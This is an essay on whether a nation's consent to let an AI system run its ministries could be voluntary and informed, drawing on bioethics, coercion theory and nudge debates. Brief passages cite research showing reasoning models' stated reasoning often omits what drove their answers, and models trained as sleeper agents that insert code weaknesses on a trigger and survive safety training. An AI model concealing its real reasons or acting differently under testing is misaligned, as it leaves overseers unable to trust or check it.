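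These replies suggest that "voluntary" has two uses. Olsaretti uses it to decide when people should bear the consequences of their choices, and a surgeon uses it to decide whether he may operate. If the ten million accepted the system because their hospitals were collapsing, the government might have permission to install it but still owe compensation to the million people who lose 2,500 a year.

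According to a passage on medical law from LSU Law Center, consent is truly voluntary only when a patient could reasonably reject the care, so it means less as treatment becomes more necessary. But a patient who couldn't reasonably reject all treatment might still have chosen a different one. A doctor who doesn't mention the alternatives can therefore undermine her consent even when she is certain to accept some treatment. A country with failing hospitals is in a similar position if it badly needs help but could get it without a handover.

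### Control by other people

Many bioethicists avoid the surgery objection by looking for interference from other people. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, say that an influence makes a decision involuntary only if it meets four conditions:

- it comes from outside the person;
- someone exerts it intentionally;
- that person has no right to exert it;
- it causes the decision.

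Gangrene fails the second condition, so the amputation is voluntary. Poverty fails it too, and the authors think this is the right result, because otherwise poor people could never decide for themselves whether to join a study. A wife's threat to leave unless her husband enters a trial for his drinking fails the third condition, since she has a right to end the marriage. A doctor's threat to abandon a patient unless she joins his study meets the first three conditions, and also the fourth if she wouldn't have joined otherwise.

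For a choice to be voluntary, Robert Nelson, Tom Beauchamp and colleagues, in *The concept of voluntary consent*, require only that the person act intentionally and be substantially free of controlling influences. They want a definition that doesn't depend on moral judgements, so they leave out who has a right to do what. They also allow that a constraining situation sometimes undermines voluntariness, depending on the circumstances and the person's psychology. Their view is therefore less definite about the amputation, since one patient might make a considered decision while another might be too terrified to make any.

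The case for keeping the moral condition comes from threats that people are entitled to make. In Millum's *Consent Under Pressure* (2013), Flora tells her boyfriend Ivan that she will break up with him unless he starts paying rent. He might mind losing her far more than having his nose broken, so her threat may control what he does. But the rent he pays still becomes hers, and a theory based only on the amount of control would have trouble explaining why.

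Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, gives another reason to focus on wrongdoing. A shortage of options is no reason to distrust a person's judgement, because someone with few options is no more likely to choose badly among them than someone with many. He finds that people's strongest intuitions about invalid consent usually involve someone violating the consenter's rights, or threatening to. If someone pushes you down a hole and then charges you a million pounds for a rope, your agreement to pay seems invalid, even though the rope is by then worth that much to you.

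### Threats, offers and baselines

It is often hard to tell whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In his 1969 paper "Coercion", Robert Nozick distinguished them by comparing the proposal with a baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that on his view a proposal is a threat if it would make the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the "normal and expected course of events", and an offer if it would make them better. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, because people can normally keep their wallets without being killed.

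It is hard to decide what counts as normal. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and one morning proposes to skip the next beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick thought the slave's preference should decide which baseline to use. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives an objection from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

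Wertheimer judges coercion against a baseline of rights. On his account, which Gauthier sets out, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves someone with no reasonable choice but to accept and also leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the person making it. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer coerces her, because rescuing swimmers is his job. Enoch (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*. A drug company may charge a patient for the medicine that will save her life, but a thief may not steal her medicine and sell it back to her. The patient must pay or die in both cases, but in the second the medicine was already hers.

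Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, rejected Nozick's reliance on rights. Nozick thought that a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation isn't coerced, since the employer is within his rights. Zimmerman thought a job offer could coerce even so, if two conditions hold:

- when the employer makes the offer, some other situation is feasible that the worker would strongly prefer to be in;
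- the employer prevents the worker from being in it.

The worker may be right to take the job, but the employer has helped to make it his best option.

Lawrence Alexander objected that Zimmerman's conditions make nearly every job offer coercive, because an employer could always hand over his capital for nothing and doesn't. The objection also applies to the developer. Suppose voters would strongly prefer a version of the system that only advised the ministries, and the developer refuses to sell it. Under Zimmerman's conditions the refusal seems coercive, but so would a shop's refusal to halve its prices. Zimmerman seems to need some view about what each side is entitled to, which he had hoped to avoid, in order to distinguish refusing to sell people something from taking away what they have.

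### Four reasons for looking dominated

Refusing the AI system can look worse than accepting it for at least four reasons: the offer is good, the alternatives were always bad, the party offering the system made them worse, or someone misdescribed them. The table shows when each reason would make the population's acceptance less than voluntary.

| Why refusing looks worse | No acceptable alternative (Olsaretti) | Inadequate range of options (Raz) | Wrongful control by others (bioethics) | Better situation kept away (Zimmerman) |
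|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer is good | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| The alternatives were always bad | If they are unacceptable and this is why people accept | If too few worthwhile options remain | Never | Never |
| The offerer made them worse | If they became unacceptable and this is why people accept | If this was coercion or left too few options | If it was deliberate, illegitimate and changed the decision | If people would strongly prefer the situation it ruled out |
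| Someone misdescribed them | If people accept because they wrongly think them unacceptable | If it was manipulation | If it was deliberate, illegitimate and changed the decision | If it keeps people from something feasible that they would strongly prefer |

**The offer is good.** If hospitals, taxes and transport already run decently and the system would run them much better, then agreeing is voluntary on every account of voluntariness. The campaign's claim that only a fool would refuse is not a threat, even if it is true. A very large benefit might still distort people's view of the risks, which bioethicists call undue inducement, but that is a problem with their understanding of the offer.

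**The alternatives were always bad.** Suppose the country has never had enough doctors, and if it refuses, people will keep dying of treatable illnesses. This case is closest to the amputation. The bioethicists would accept the country's consent, and I think most people would agree if the offer came from a foreign charity that owed the country nothing.

A government's position differs from the charity's. Gauthier compares the gangrene patient with a mother whose child needs an operation that the state won't pay for. A millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer sees no coercion, because the millionaire owes her nothing. Gauthier replies that a different health policy would have spared the mother her choice, whereas no policy could have saved the patient's leg. If citizens have a right to emergency care and the government will provide it only through the AI system, the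 government is acting like the lifeguard, even if the hospitals have been bad for years.

**The offerer made the alternatives worse.** Suppose the government had neglected the ministries for years so that voters would give up on them. With proper upkeep, refusing would have meant a gain of 1,500 per person in growth and no change in recession, instead of the +500 and −1,000 on the ballot paper. Accepting would still have looked better in both columns, but its average advantage would have been 1,000 a year instead of 2,000.

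A voter who would give up 1,500 a year to keep the ministries would have refused the system for an extra 1,000, but after the neglect she accepts it for an extra 2,000. By Olsaretti's definition, her choice is voluntary because refusing is still bearable. On the view of Appelbaum and colleagues, it is involuntary because the government deliberately and wrongly worsened her alternatives, and this changed her decision. The second verdict is better, but it doesn't apply to a neighbour who would have accepted either way, because the government wronged him too but didn't cause his decision.

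**Someone misdescribed the alternatives.** A campaign that falsely predicts the collapse of the hospitals puts voters in Hilda's position. They accept the policy because they believe they have no acceptable alternative, so on Colburn's account their choice is not voluntary, whether the campaigners lied or were honestly mistaken. For Appelbaum and colleagues, an honest mistake would not make the choice involuntary, because it is not an attempt to control anyone. The voters would still be badly informed, however, and their consent could fail for that reason.

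A smaller misdescription is harder to classify. The ballot might leave out the better option of keeping the ministries and having the system advise them. Voters who never hear of that option choose between two acceptable ones, so Olsaretti and Colburn would call their choice voluntary. But if officials left it out to get a handover, they controlled the result about as effectively as a threat would have.

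### When rival countries have already accepted

Competition can make refusing worse without any action by the government or the developer. Suppose every neighbouring country has adopted a similar system, and their firms now undercut the invented country's exporters. Refusing would cost each person an extra 1,500 during growth and 4,000 during recession. The average advantage of accepting rises from 2,000 to 4,500, although the system is no better than before.

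On Olsaretti's account, this pressure makes consent non-voluntary for people who accept because they would otherwise be left with nothing to live on. Appelbaum and colleagues would disagree if the neighbours were only trying to improve their own economies. The neighbours resemble Frankfurt's merchant, who hasn't threatened anyone, even though his customers are worse off.

The case would be different if a neighbour threatened to cut off the country's electricity unless it adopted the system. The pressure would then be deliberate, but it would come from a third party, since the voters would be giving their consent to their own government. Millum distinguishes three kinds of third-party pressure. Consent remains valid if people could reasonably resist the pressure, or if the third party has a right to apply it. It is not valid if the pressure is illegitimate and strong enough to control the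 decision, as the threat of a blackout would be.

Millum thinks it is sometimes permissible to act on invalid consent. In one of his cases, a thug will beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo, and she asks the tattooist to go ahead. Her consent is invalid, but the tattooist may do it, because he can't otherwise protect her and she prefers the tattoo to the beating. Millum's test is whether going ahead is a reasonable joint decision, one they would reach if each took the other's interests as seriously as their own. If the tattooist could easily fool the thug with a drawing in ink, he should do that instead.

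Enoch thinks that consent under such pressure can be fully valid. He argues that people consent to one thing *rather than another*, and that what they are entitled to from the recipient decides which comparison matters. A man who hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened him agrees to pay rather than go unprotected. He doesn't agree to pay rather than live without the threat, but the bodyguard doesn't owe him freedom from threats, so the bodyguard may keep the fee. If the bodyguard was working with the thug, the man was entitled to more from him, and the consent is invalid. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) argue in *Consenting Under Coercion* that consent under such pressure is partially valid.

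On Enoch's view, the ten million could validly consent to the system to avoid a blackout, provided that their government had no part in the threat. The developer would need more scrutiny. It would wrong the ten million if it paid a neighbour to threaten them, but probably not if it sold the neighbours the same system and then warned everyone else not to fall behind, which is aggressive marketing.

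Enoch adds that someone who knows a thug forced a stranger to give him money has a duty to keep it safe and return it once the danger has passed, if he can do so without much trouble. By the same reasoning, a government that adopted the system to avoid a blackout would owe its citizens a temporary arrangement if one was feasible. Millum's test supports the same conclusion, since voters and officials deciding together would be unlikely to close the ministries permanently to meet a threat that might last two years.

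Ordinary competition raises a different problem, because the neighbours' adoption of AI may have removed an option that all the countries preferred. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that workers were collectively unfree because they couldn't all leave the working class together, even though each might be free to leave it. Countries racing to adopt AI may be in the reverse position, since they could all hold back together but none can bring that about by refusing alone.

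*Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) argues that consent given under a third party's coercion is valid if the person's options include everything the recipient of the consent has a duty to offer, and none that both reduce her autonomy and are ones the recipient has a duty not to offer. If the same is true of competition, a government can't be at fault for leaving "nobody adopts" off the ballot when it has no power to deliver it. But if the neighbours had proposed a treaty and the government ignored them because it wanted the system, its voters could fairly say they should have had another choice.

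## Can people be informed about an offer this large and this hard to check?

A voter may face no threat and be able to live with either answer, yet have little idea what she is agreeing to. The AI system on the ballot would make tens of thousands of spending decisions a year. Suppose that even its developer couldn't trace why it moved forty million from rural clinics to dialysis. Valid consent has to be informed, but bioethicists disagree about how informed. Their debate began with medical patients, most of whom can't follow their surgeon's reasoning either.

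### How much a voter has to understand

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp 1986) sets a demanding standard by defining informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives one if she substantially understands what she is doing, nobody else substantially controls her, and she intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. Going along with a proposal is not enough. In Faden and Beauchamp's comparison, a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't permitted it. Someone who authorises an operation takes on some responsibility for it and lends the surgeon her authority to carry it out, and she must know she is doing both.

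Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, 19-year-old Carol decides after long thought to give her twin sister a kidney, in a state where nobody under 21 can consent to surgery. She has authorised the transplant, though her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a referendum result could bind everyone in law even though few yes voters had authorised anything in this sense. Faden and Beauchamp cite a survey in which one of the American public's most common answers was that informed consent means letting the doctor do whatever he sees fit.

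Millum and Bromwich read Faden and Beauchamp as requiring that a person understand every fact that would incline her towards yes or no. Those facts differ among the ten million voters, so no single leaflet could meet this standard for everyone. For example, a nurse who would vote no if she knew that the system cuts night staffing first has to know this, while a neighbour who wouldn't care does not.

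Even so, the standard doesn't require her to understand the system's reasoning. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could, in an unusual case, authorise her doctor to make all her treatment decisions. A voter could do the same with the AI system if she knew she was doing so. The facts that matter to her would then be about the system as a delegate, such as how often it is badly wrong, who can stop it, and what happens to the people it turns down, and the developer may not know these either.

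In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Manson and O'Neill think that bioethicists are wrong to picture information as something that flows from one person into another. They look instead at what people do when they communicate. On their view, consent waives particular obligations, such as the surgeon's obligation not to cut his patient. They argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that making it more specific doesn't always make it ethically better. But the surgeon still has to communicate intelligibly, accurately and honestly about what is relevant.

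A voter would need to know which obligations she is waiving. Suppose ministers now have to answer in parliament for every hospital closure, and officials have to give reasons to any patient they turn away. If the ballot paper states plainly that ministers would no longer have to answer for closures but patients would still be given reasons, she can decide whether to accept that without knowing how the system weighs clinics against dialysis. But the remaining obligations are worth something only if they still bind somebody. A court will hold a surgeon to his duty not to operate drunk, even if the patient has signed a consent form. Closing the ministries would remove many of the people who now enforce such obligations on the government's behalf.

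Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require even less. In their view, a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. For the third requirement, she and the person asking for consent must share an understanding of what he will gain the right to do to her.

They test this with the example of Vincent, who agrees to have a needle put into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for drawing blood, but the doctor means a much larger one, which he would have refused. Whether his consent is valid depends on what he thought she was asking. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has agreed to the large one, even though he never imagined it. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, he and the doctor failed to communicate, and he hasn't consented to anything.

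The same test shows when consent to an AI running the transport budget covers closing a railway line. A voter who takes "running the budget" to mean making all the spending decisions about transport has consented to closures, even though she never thought of them. Another voter takes it to mean dividing money among the existing lines. If the developer meant more than that, the second voter's consent doesn't cover closures, and it might not cover anything.

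On the minimal account, people needn't understand the risks to give valid consent. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early trial of a vaccine after his doctor has carefully explained the dangers, and a week later he says he is sure it is safe because she is a doctor. Nothing in the account invalidates his consent. Millum and Bromwich have a separate rule for withheld information, which makes the account less lenient than it sounds. Miguel's consent is valid if the vaccine has a side effect that nobody knows about, but invalid if his doctor knows about the side effect and doesn't tell him, even though he is equally ignorant in both cases. They conclude that his consent fails in the second case because she controls his decision.

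On this explanation, a developer that hides test results showing that the system leaves small hospitals short of resources hasn't obtained valid consent from anyone who would have opposed the system after seeing them. The explanation works badly for a developer that never ran the test. That developer doesn't know about the problem, so it isn't controlling anyone, and the voters' consent stands. A company could therefore protect itself by not testing, which is a poor incentive when most of what anyone will learn about the system before the vote comes from the company's own tests. Holding the developer responsible for what it ought to have found out would fix this, but the explanation could then no longer rest on control alone.

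The demanding standard faces a strong practical objection. Millum and Bromwich point out in another article that decades of studies have found variable and often poor understanding among participants in medical research. If valid consent requires understanding everything material, many of them never validly consented, however carefully the researchers explained the study. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, in his Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*, also rejects the idea that valid consent requires understanding the standard disclosure. Elections would have the same problem as medical research, because hardly any voter could meet the demanding standard on a party's tax plans.

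The minimal account is probably closer to the truth about a single voter's consent, but it depends heavily on the honesty and diligence of whoever wrote the ballot paper. If consent turns out to have been invalid, people may also have a claim to what they gave away. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who mishears a request for her lawn blower as one for her lawn mower, and says yes. If the man had asked to own the blower, she would have cause to ask for it back. A population that found out it had misunderstood the offer could likewise claim its ministries back, though they might no longer exist.

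### Rule by a system nobody can follow

A voter can consent to the system without understanding its reasoning, then, at least on the less demanding accounts. The system might still lack legitimacy when it uses that reasoning against someone who voted no, or who was a child at the time. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), gives the best-known argument that it would. By "algocracy" he means a way of governing in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He adapts the argument from Estlund's objection to rule by experts:

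1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So relying on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is Amazon, which stocked some of its warehouses by giving each item a barcode and putting it wherever there was space, so unrelated products sat side by side. Everyone could see why this was efficient, but no worker could find anything without directions from the algorithm. Danaher fears that governments will adopt systems for equally good reasons and become just as dependent on them.

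Danaher thinks citizens need more than a general idea of how a system works if it has power to coerce them. Telling them only that a tax system picks out those most likely to be cheating, for instance, would fail to treat them as equals. They needn't know every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that count against them. He thinks this is hard to achieve because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each algorithm interacts with many others. He doesn't think requiring human review solves the problem, because reviewers either can't follow the system or become a new elite whom everyone else has to trust.

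Today's AI systems can explain a decision in fluent prose, which the algorithms Danaher had in mind could not, but the explanation may not give the system's real reasons. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and later ones may do better, but a patient with a letter explaining why the system refused her a new hip would need some way to tell whether the letter gave the real reasons.

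Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and he takes seriously the argument that a well-built system could be less biased than officials. He weighs opacity against those gains and doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. He is pessimistic because he doubts that anyone can have the gains without the opacity.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only through the breaches of duties and of people's rights that follow from it, and that calling opacity illegitimate in itself is an oversimplification. A minister who won't say why he closed a hospital, for example, fails in a duty to the patients. An algorithm doesn't seem to be bound by duties in that way, so Volkov argues that standards made for human rulers apply to it with less force, and that its critics must find another ground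 for their objection.

The obvious answer is that the people who choose to use the algorithm still have duties. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) holds that whoever designs, deploys or uses an automated decision system must still meet the requirements of legitimacy. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. As long as the invented country's parliament can reject the health budget, it owes the woman who did not get a hip replacement an explanation of why it let the budget stand.

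This answer gets weaker as people withdraw from the decisions. After a full handover, the last people who owed anyone reasons would be those who approved it. Volkov's point is then strongest when someone the system has treated badly can do the least about it. That looks to me like a reason to keep someone answerable rather than to conclude that nobody needs to be.

### When a good record is enough

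People often rely on things they don't understand. A patient accepts a general anaesthetic because millions of others have woken up from one, and an explanation of how it works would help her little. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, offer a standard that a track record could meet. A policy can be legitimate partly because it is good, provided that people believe this for sound reasons, and the better the evidence, the less the policy needs to rest on democratic will alone.

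They then show how a track record can mislead, using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen and draws red boxes on a map for the police. When police in Santa Cruz tested it in July 2011, burglaries were 27% lower than in the previous July. One month in one city proves little, and a later RAND Corporation trial of a similar system found no statistically significant effect on crime. But Rubel and colleagues are more troubled by how police used the evidence. Officers elsewhere stayed inside the red boxes questioning people, and Los Angeles sent helicopters to the boxes. Police were relying on a record in predicting burglaries to support quite different uses. The developer of the AI system would be doing the same if it offered a successful pilot in scheduling operating theatres as a reason to let the system set taxes.

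Suppose the pilot does match the job. The system has made 1,000 decisions of the kind it would make nationally, and none has gone seriously wrong. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious observer can ask how large p could be before a clean record became a surprise, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

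n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Decisions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 50,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
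| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

A thousand decisions without a serious failure are therefore compatible with 150 serious failures in the first 50,000. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the pilot can't show that. A single failure in the pilot would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 237 in 50,000.

Whether a 0.3% rate of serious errors is good enough depends on how often officials get the same decisions seriously wrong. If their rate is 1%, the pilot is decent evidence that the system does better, and a voter could reasonably rely on it without understanding how. Relying on a pilot this way works best for decisions that are frequent, similar to one another, and that someone other than the developer can quickly show to be right or wrong.

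It works much less well for a fault in the system as a whole. With the figures used earlier, accepting stops being worthwhile if the chance of a hidden fault that causes a loss of 8,000 a year reaches one in five. If each country that adopted the system were a separate trial, fourteen countries without a fault would bring the upper bound on that chance just below one in five. (For numbers this small, the full formula is more accurate than 3/n.) But all fourteen would be running copies of one model, so a fault in one would likely be in all of them. In the worst case, they would count as a single trial, which rules out almost nothing.

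The 3/n bound assumes that the pilot's cases resemble the ones to come. If a severe epidemic arrives about once in twenty years, a two-year pilot has a 90% chance of not including one, and a thousand good decisions in ordinary winters are very weak evidence of how the AI would decide during an epidemic.

**Delayed failures.** In a pilot, a decision counts as a success until someone discovers that it failed. If the system cuts back a cancer screening programme and the extra deaths begin eight years later, a three-year pilot will not detect them. If only one serious failure in ten is discovered before the pilot ends, the upper bound on the true rate rises tenfold to 3%, which allows for up to 1,500 serious failures in 50,000 decisions.

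**Hidden failures.** Seeing more decisions doesn't help if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. American regulators found that on the road some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that such a system is possible, not that one would arise by accident. Still, a voter can't rule one out by looking at the results of a pilot, since they would look just as good as an honest system's. Someone would have to inspect the system itself, which again raises the problem of understanding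 it.

### Does a large benefit stop people looking?

Even when evidence is available, people may not examine it if the offer is attractive enough. Ethics committees have long limited what researchers may pay volunteers because they fear this effect, known as undue inducement. Economists and doctors have now tested whether it happens.

The economist Sandro Ambuehl ran two experiments, with 671 and 406 participants, for *Can Incentives Cause Harm?* In one, he offered people either a small or a large sum to eat insects, and let them choose between information that encouraged eating them and information that discouraged it. Those offered the larger sum chose the encouraging information more often. Ambuehl proves that a perfectly rational person might do the same, although this behavior looks like the effect that ethics committees fear.

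To see why, suppose someone doesn't know whether eating the insects will be harmless or will disgust her so much that she would pay $40 to undo it. If the payment is $3, wrongly agreeing costs her $37 and wrongly refusing costs her $3, so she should look for warnings. If it is $30, wrongly agreeing costs her $10 and wrongly refusing costs her $30, so it makes sense to look for reasons to go ahead. Ambuehl therefore checked how good people's decisions were. A substantial minority chose badly, but higher payments didn't make this worse in a way that would justify a cap.

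*Who Opts In?*, by Ambuehl, Axel Ockenfels and Colin Stewart, reports a subtler effect. Higher payments disproportionately attract people who find it hard to learn what they are agreeing to. These people also decide with less information, so they are more likely to be disappointed. The group that says yes is therefore less well informed on average, even if no individual's judgement has changed.

Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, tested the question by randomly varying the payment offered to patients who were deciding whether to join two real clinical trials, one on giving up smoking and one on walking more. In the smoking trial, 22% agreed to join for nothing, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. Payment made no clear difference in the walking trial, where 45% agreed for nothing, 48% for $100 and 43% for $300. The researchers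 found no sign in either trial that higher payment made people who considered the trial risky less put off by the risk, as would be expected if payment blinded them to danger. People offered more also spent about as long on the risk sections of the consent form as people offered less, and understood the trial about as well.

Large payments can make people more careful. *Informative Inducement* (Cryder et al., 2010) found in three experiments that people took a higher payment as a sign that a study was riskier, and spent longer looking at information about its risks. Even so, they were more willing to take part when the payment was higher.

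So more money led people to seek encouragement in Ambuehl's experiment, left their reading unchanged in Halpern's, and made them read more about risks in Cryder's. The results may differ partly because Halpern's patients had a consent form that set out the risks whether they wanted to know or not, while Ambuehl's participants chose which side to hear from. Voters are more like Ambuehl's participants, because they choose which newspapers to read and which campaigners to listen to.

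The offer is far larger than anything in these experiments. A payment of $500 is much less than 2,000 a year for life, and a smoking study ends within months. An ethics committee had also checked the trials beforehand, so patients who skimmed the consent form took less of a risk than voters would. It is also unclear whether voters would treat a large benefit as a warning. When a researcher pays $500 for an afternoon, people suspect that something is wrong with the study, but voters could take a forecast that the system will save billions simply as a sign that the system is good.

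Voters also have less reason to look closely than people who are about to eat an insect. Suppose one vote in a close referendum has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, and studying the contract would save a voter from an error costing every resident 2,000 a year. Her own expected gain from studying it is then 0.002 a year. Raising the stakes tenfold makes it 0.02, which still isn't worth an evening. If she cares about each of the other ten million residents as much as about herself, the expected gain is about 20,000 a year, which would justify a week of study. People who ignore the details may therefore be doing so because they don't think of the vote as something they do for others, rather than because they are irrational or dazzled by the money. Capping the benefit wouldn't change that.

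### Asking another AI

A voter who can't check the offer herself may ask an AI assistant about it. Danaher considered this too and was doubtful, partly because strong human players could be a handicap in the human-computer teams that then played the best chess. They were too inclined to overrule the computer. People who use AI well may likewise have to defer to it, and so get good answers without much understanding.

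Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how far people defer to AI. In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, they set reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, and secretly controlled whether the available AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. On these accuracy figures, an assistant improves average results if it is right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625), so deferring to a good assistant is sensible for puzzles.

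Experts can also miss errors in AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a twenty-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

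An assistant's average accuracy matters less for a referendum than for puzzles or patients. When a million people each ask a friend about the offer, many of the friends' mistakes cancel out. If the same million people each ask one of three or four assistants, a mistake by one assistant can move hundreds of thousands of votes in the same direction, even if nobody designed it to persuade. The developer's own assistant would be an especially weak check, because it may share the blind spots of the system on the ballot.

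In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They did better, but a faulty assistant still lowered their scores. A voter gets only one question and may wait years to learn whether the assistant's answer was good.

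## Can officials or AI steer a choice and still call it free?

An AI assistant can mislead voters by accident, but officials and developers can also deliberately push them towards yes without threats or lies. They could make acceptance the default, print it first on the ballot paper, or supply a chatbot that argues for it. Governments already use milder versions of these methods to get people to save more and eat better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have defended the practice since 2003, calling it libertarian paternalism.

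### Steering people who can leave

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, and libertarian if people remain free to choose something else. Their main example is a workplace pension. The company enrols every employee, and anyone who would rather have the money now fills in a form to opt out. Enrolment is then the default, the option people get if they do nothing. In a study they cite, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), 49% of employees participated when they had to sign up and 86% when enrolment was automatic.

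Sunstein and Thaler argue that some steering is unavoidable. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put the healthiest food first, or the most fattening, or arrange everything at random. She could also try to give people what they would have chosen anyway, but if their choices depend on the arrangement, there may be nothing they would have chosen anyway. Since something has to come first, it may as well be food that is good for people.

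Customers can still walk past the fruit to the cake, and doing so should take almost no effort. In *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein calls this "one-click paternalism". In *Nudge* (2008), the book that gave such methods their popular name, he and Thaler write that the aim is also to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves".

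The cafeteria argument works less well for a ballot paper. Somebody has to decide whether "accept" or "refuse" comes first, but the government can print half the papers each way. Random order seems perverse in a cafeteria whose director wants people to be healthy, but it is obviously right in a referendum, where officials are asking for permission and should not influence the answer. Similarly, a surgeon can't avoid choosing her words, but she can give both the survival rate and the death rate. Sunstein and Thaler note that patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead.

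### Influence that bypasses judgement

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that a nudge can weaken people's control over their own evaluations even when every option stays open. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt with someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but still makes her own choice among them, whereas the person who got the message has lost some control over what he thinks worth doing. Hausman and Welch call this kind of influence "alarmingly intrusive".

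Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, answers that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because customs, shops and even the weather nudge people too. He thinks critics should say which nudges are wrong. Hausman and Welch can accept much of this. For instance, they don't object to cooling-off periods, which help people think without steering them toward either choice.

Following a default can also be a reasonable judgement. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Friedman describes an employee who doesn't know which pension option is better and accepts the default. This could be sensible if her employer had picked it to suit its staff. Friedman adds that this reasoning breaks down once people learn that the government set the default to change their behaviour. Voters would be mistaken to treat a default as neutral advice if officials had chosen it to get a yes.

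Openness alone may not solve the problem. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues told people filling in instructions for their end-of-life care that the form's default might sway them. The default still affected their choices.

### Are there true preferences to respect?

People's own judgement is an easy standard to apply when they already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Luke, who has heart disease, keeps forgetting his pills and is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Thomas is a harder case because he can't decide whether to have an operation. He goes ahead if his doctor stresses how much he could lose without it, refuses if she stresses how much he could lose by having it, and is equally content either way. Sunstein admits that the standard doesn't settle what she should say.

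Sugden (2017), in a reply with the same title, thinks the problem is more basic, because Thomas may not stay content. Just before the operation, he might look at a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement changes with the context, so the doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

One solution is to work out what Thomas would want with full information and no biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach for assuming a rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell. Sugden sees no psychological basis for this inner agent. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that the approach conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people lack a stable ranking of their options.

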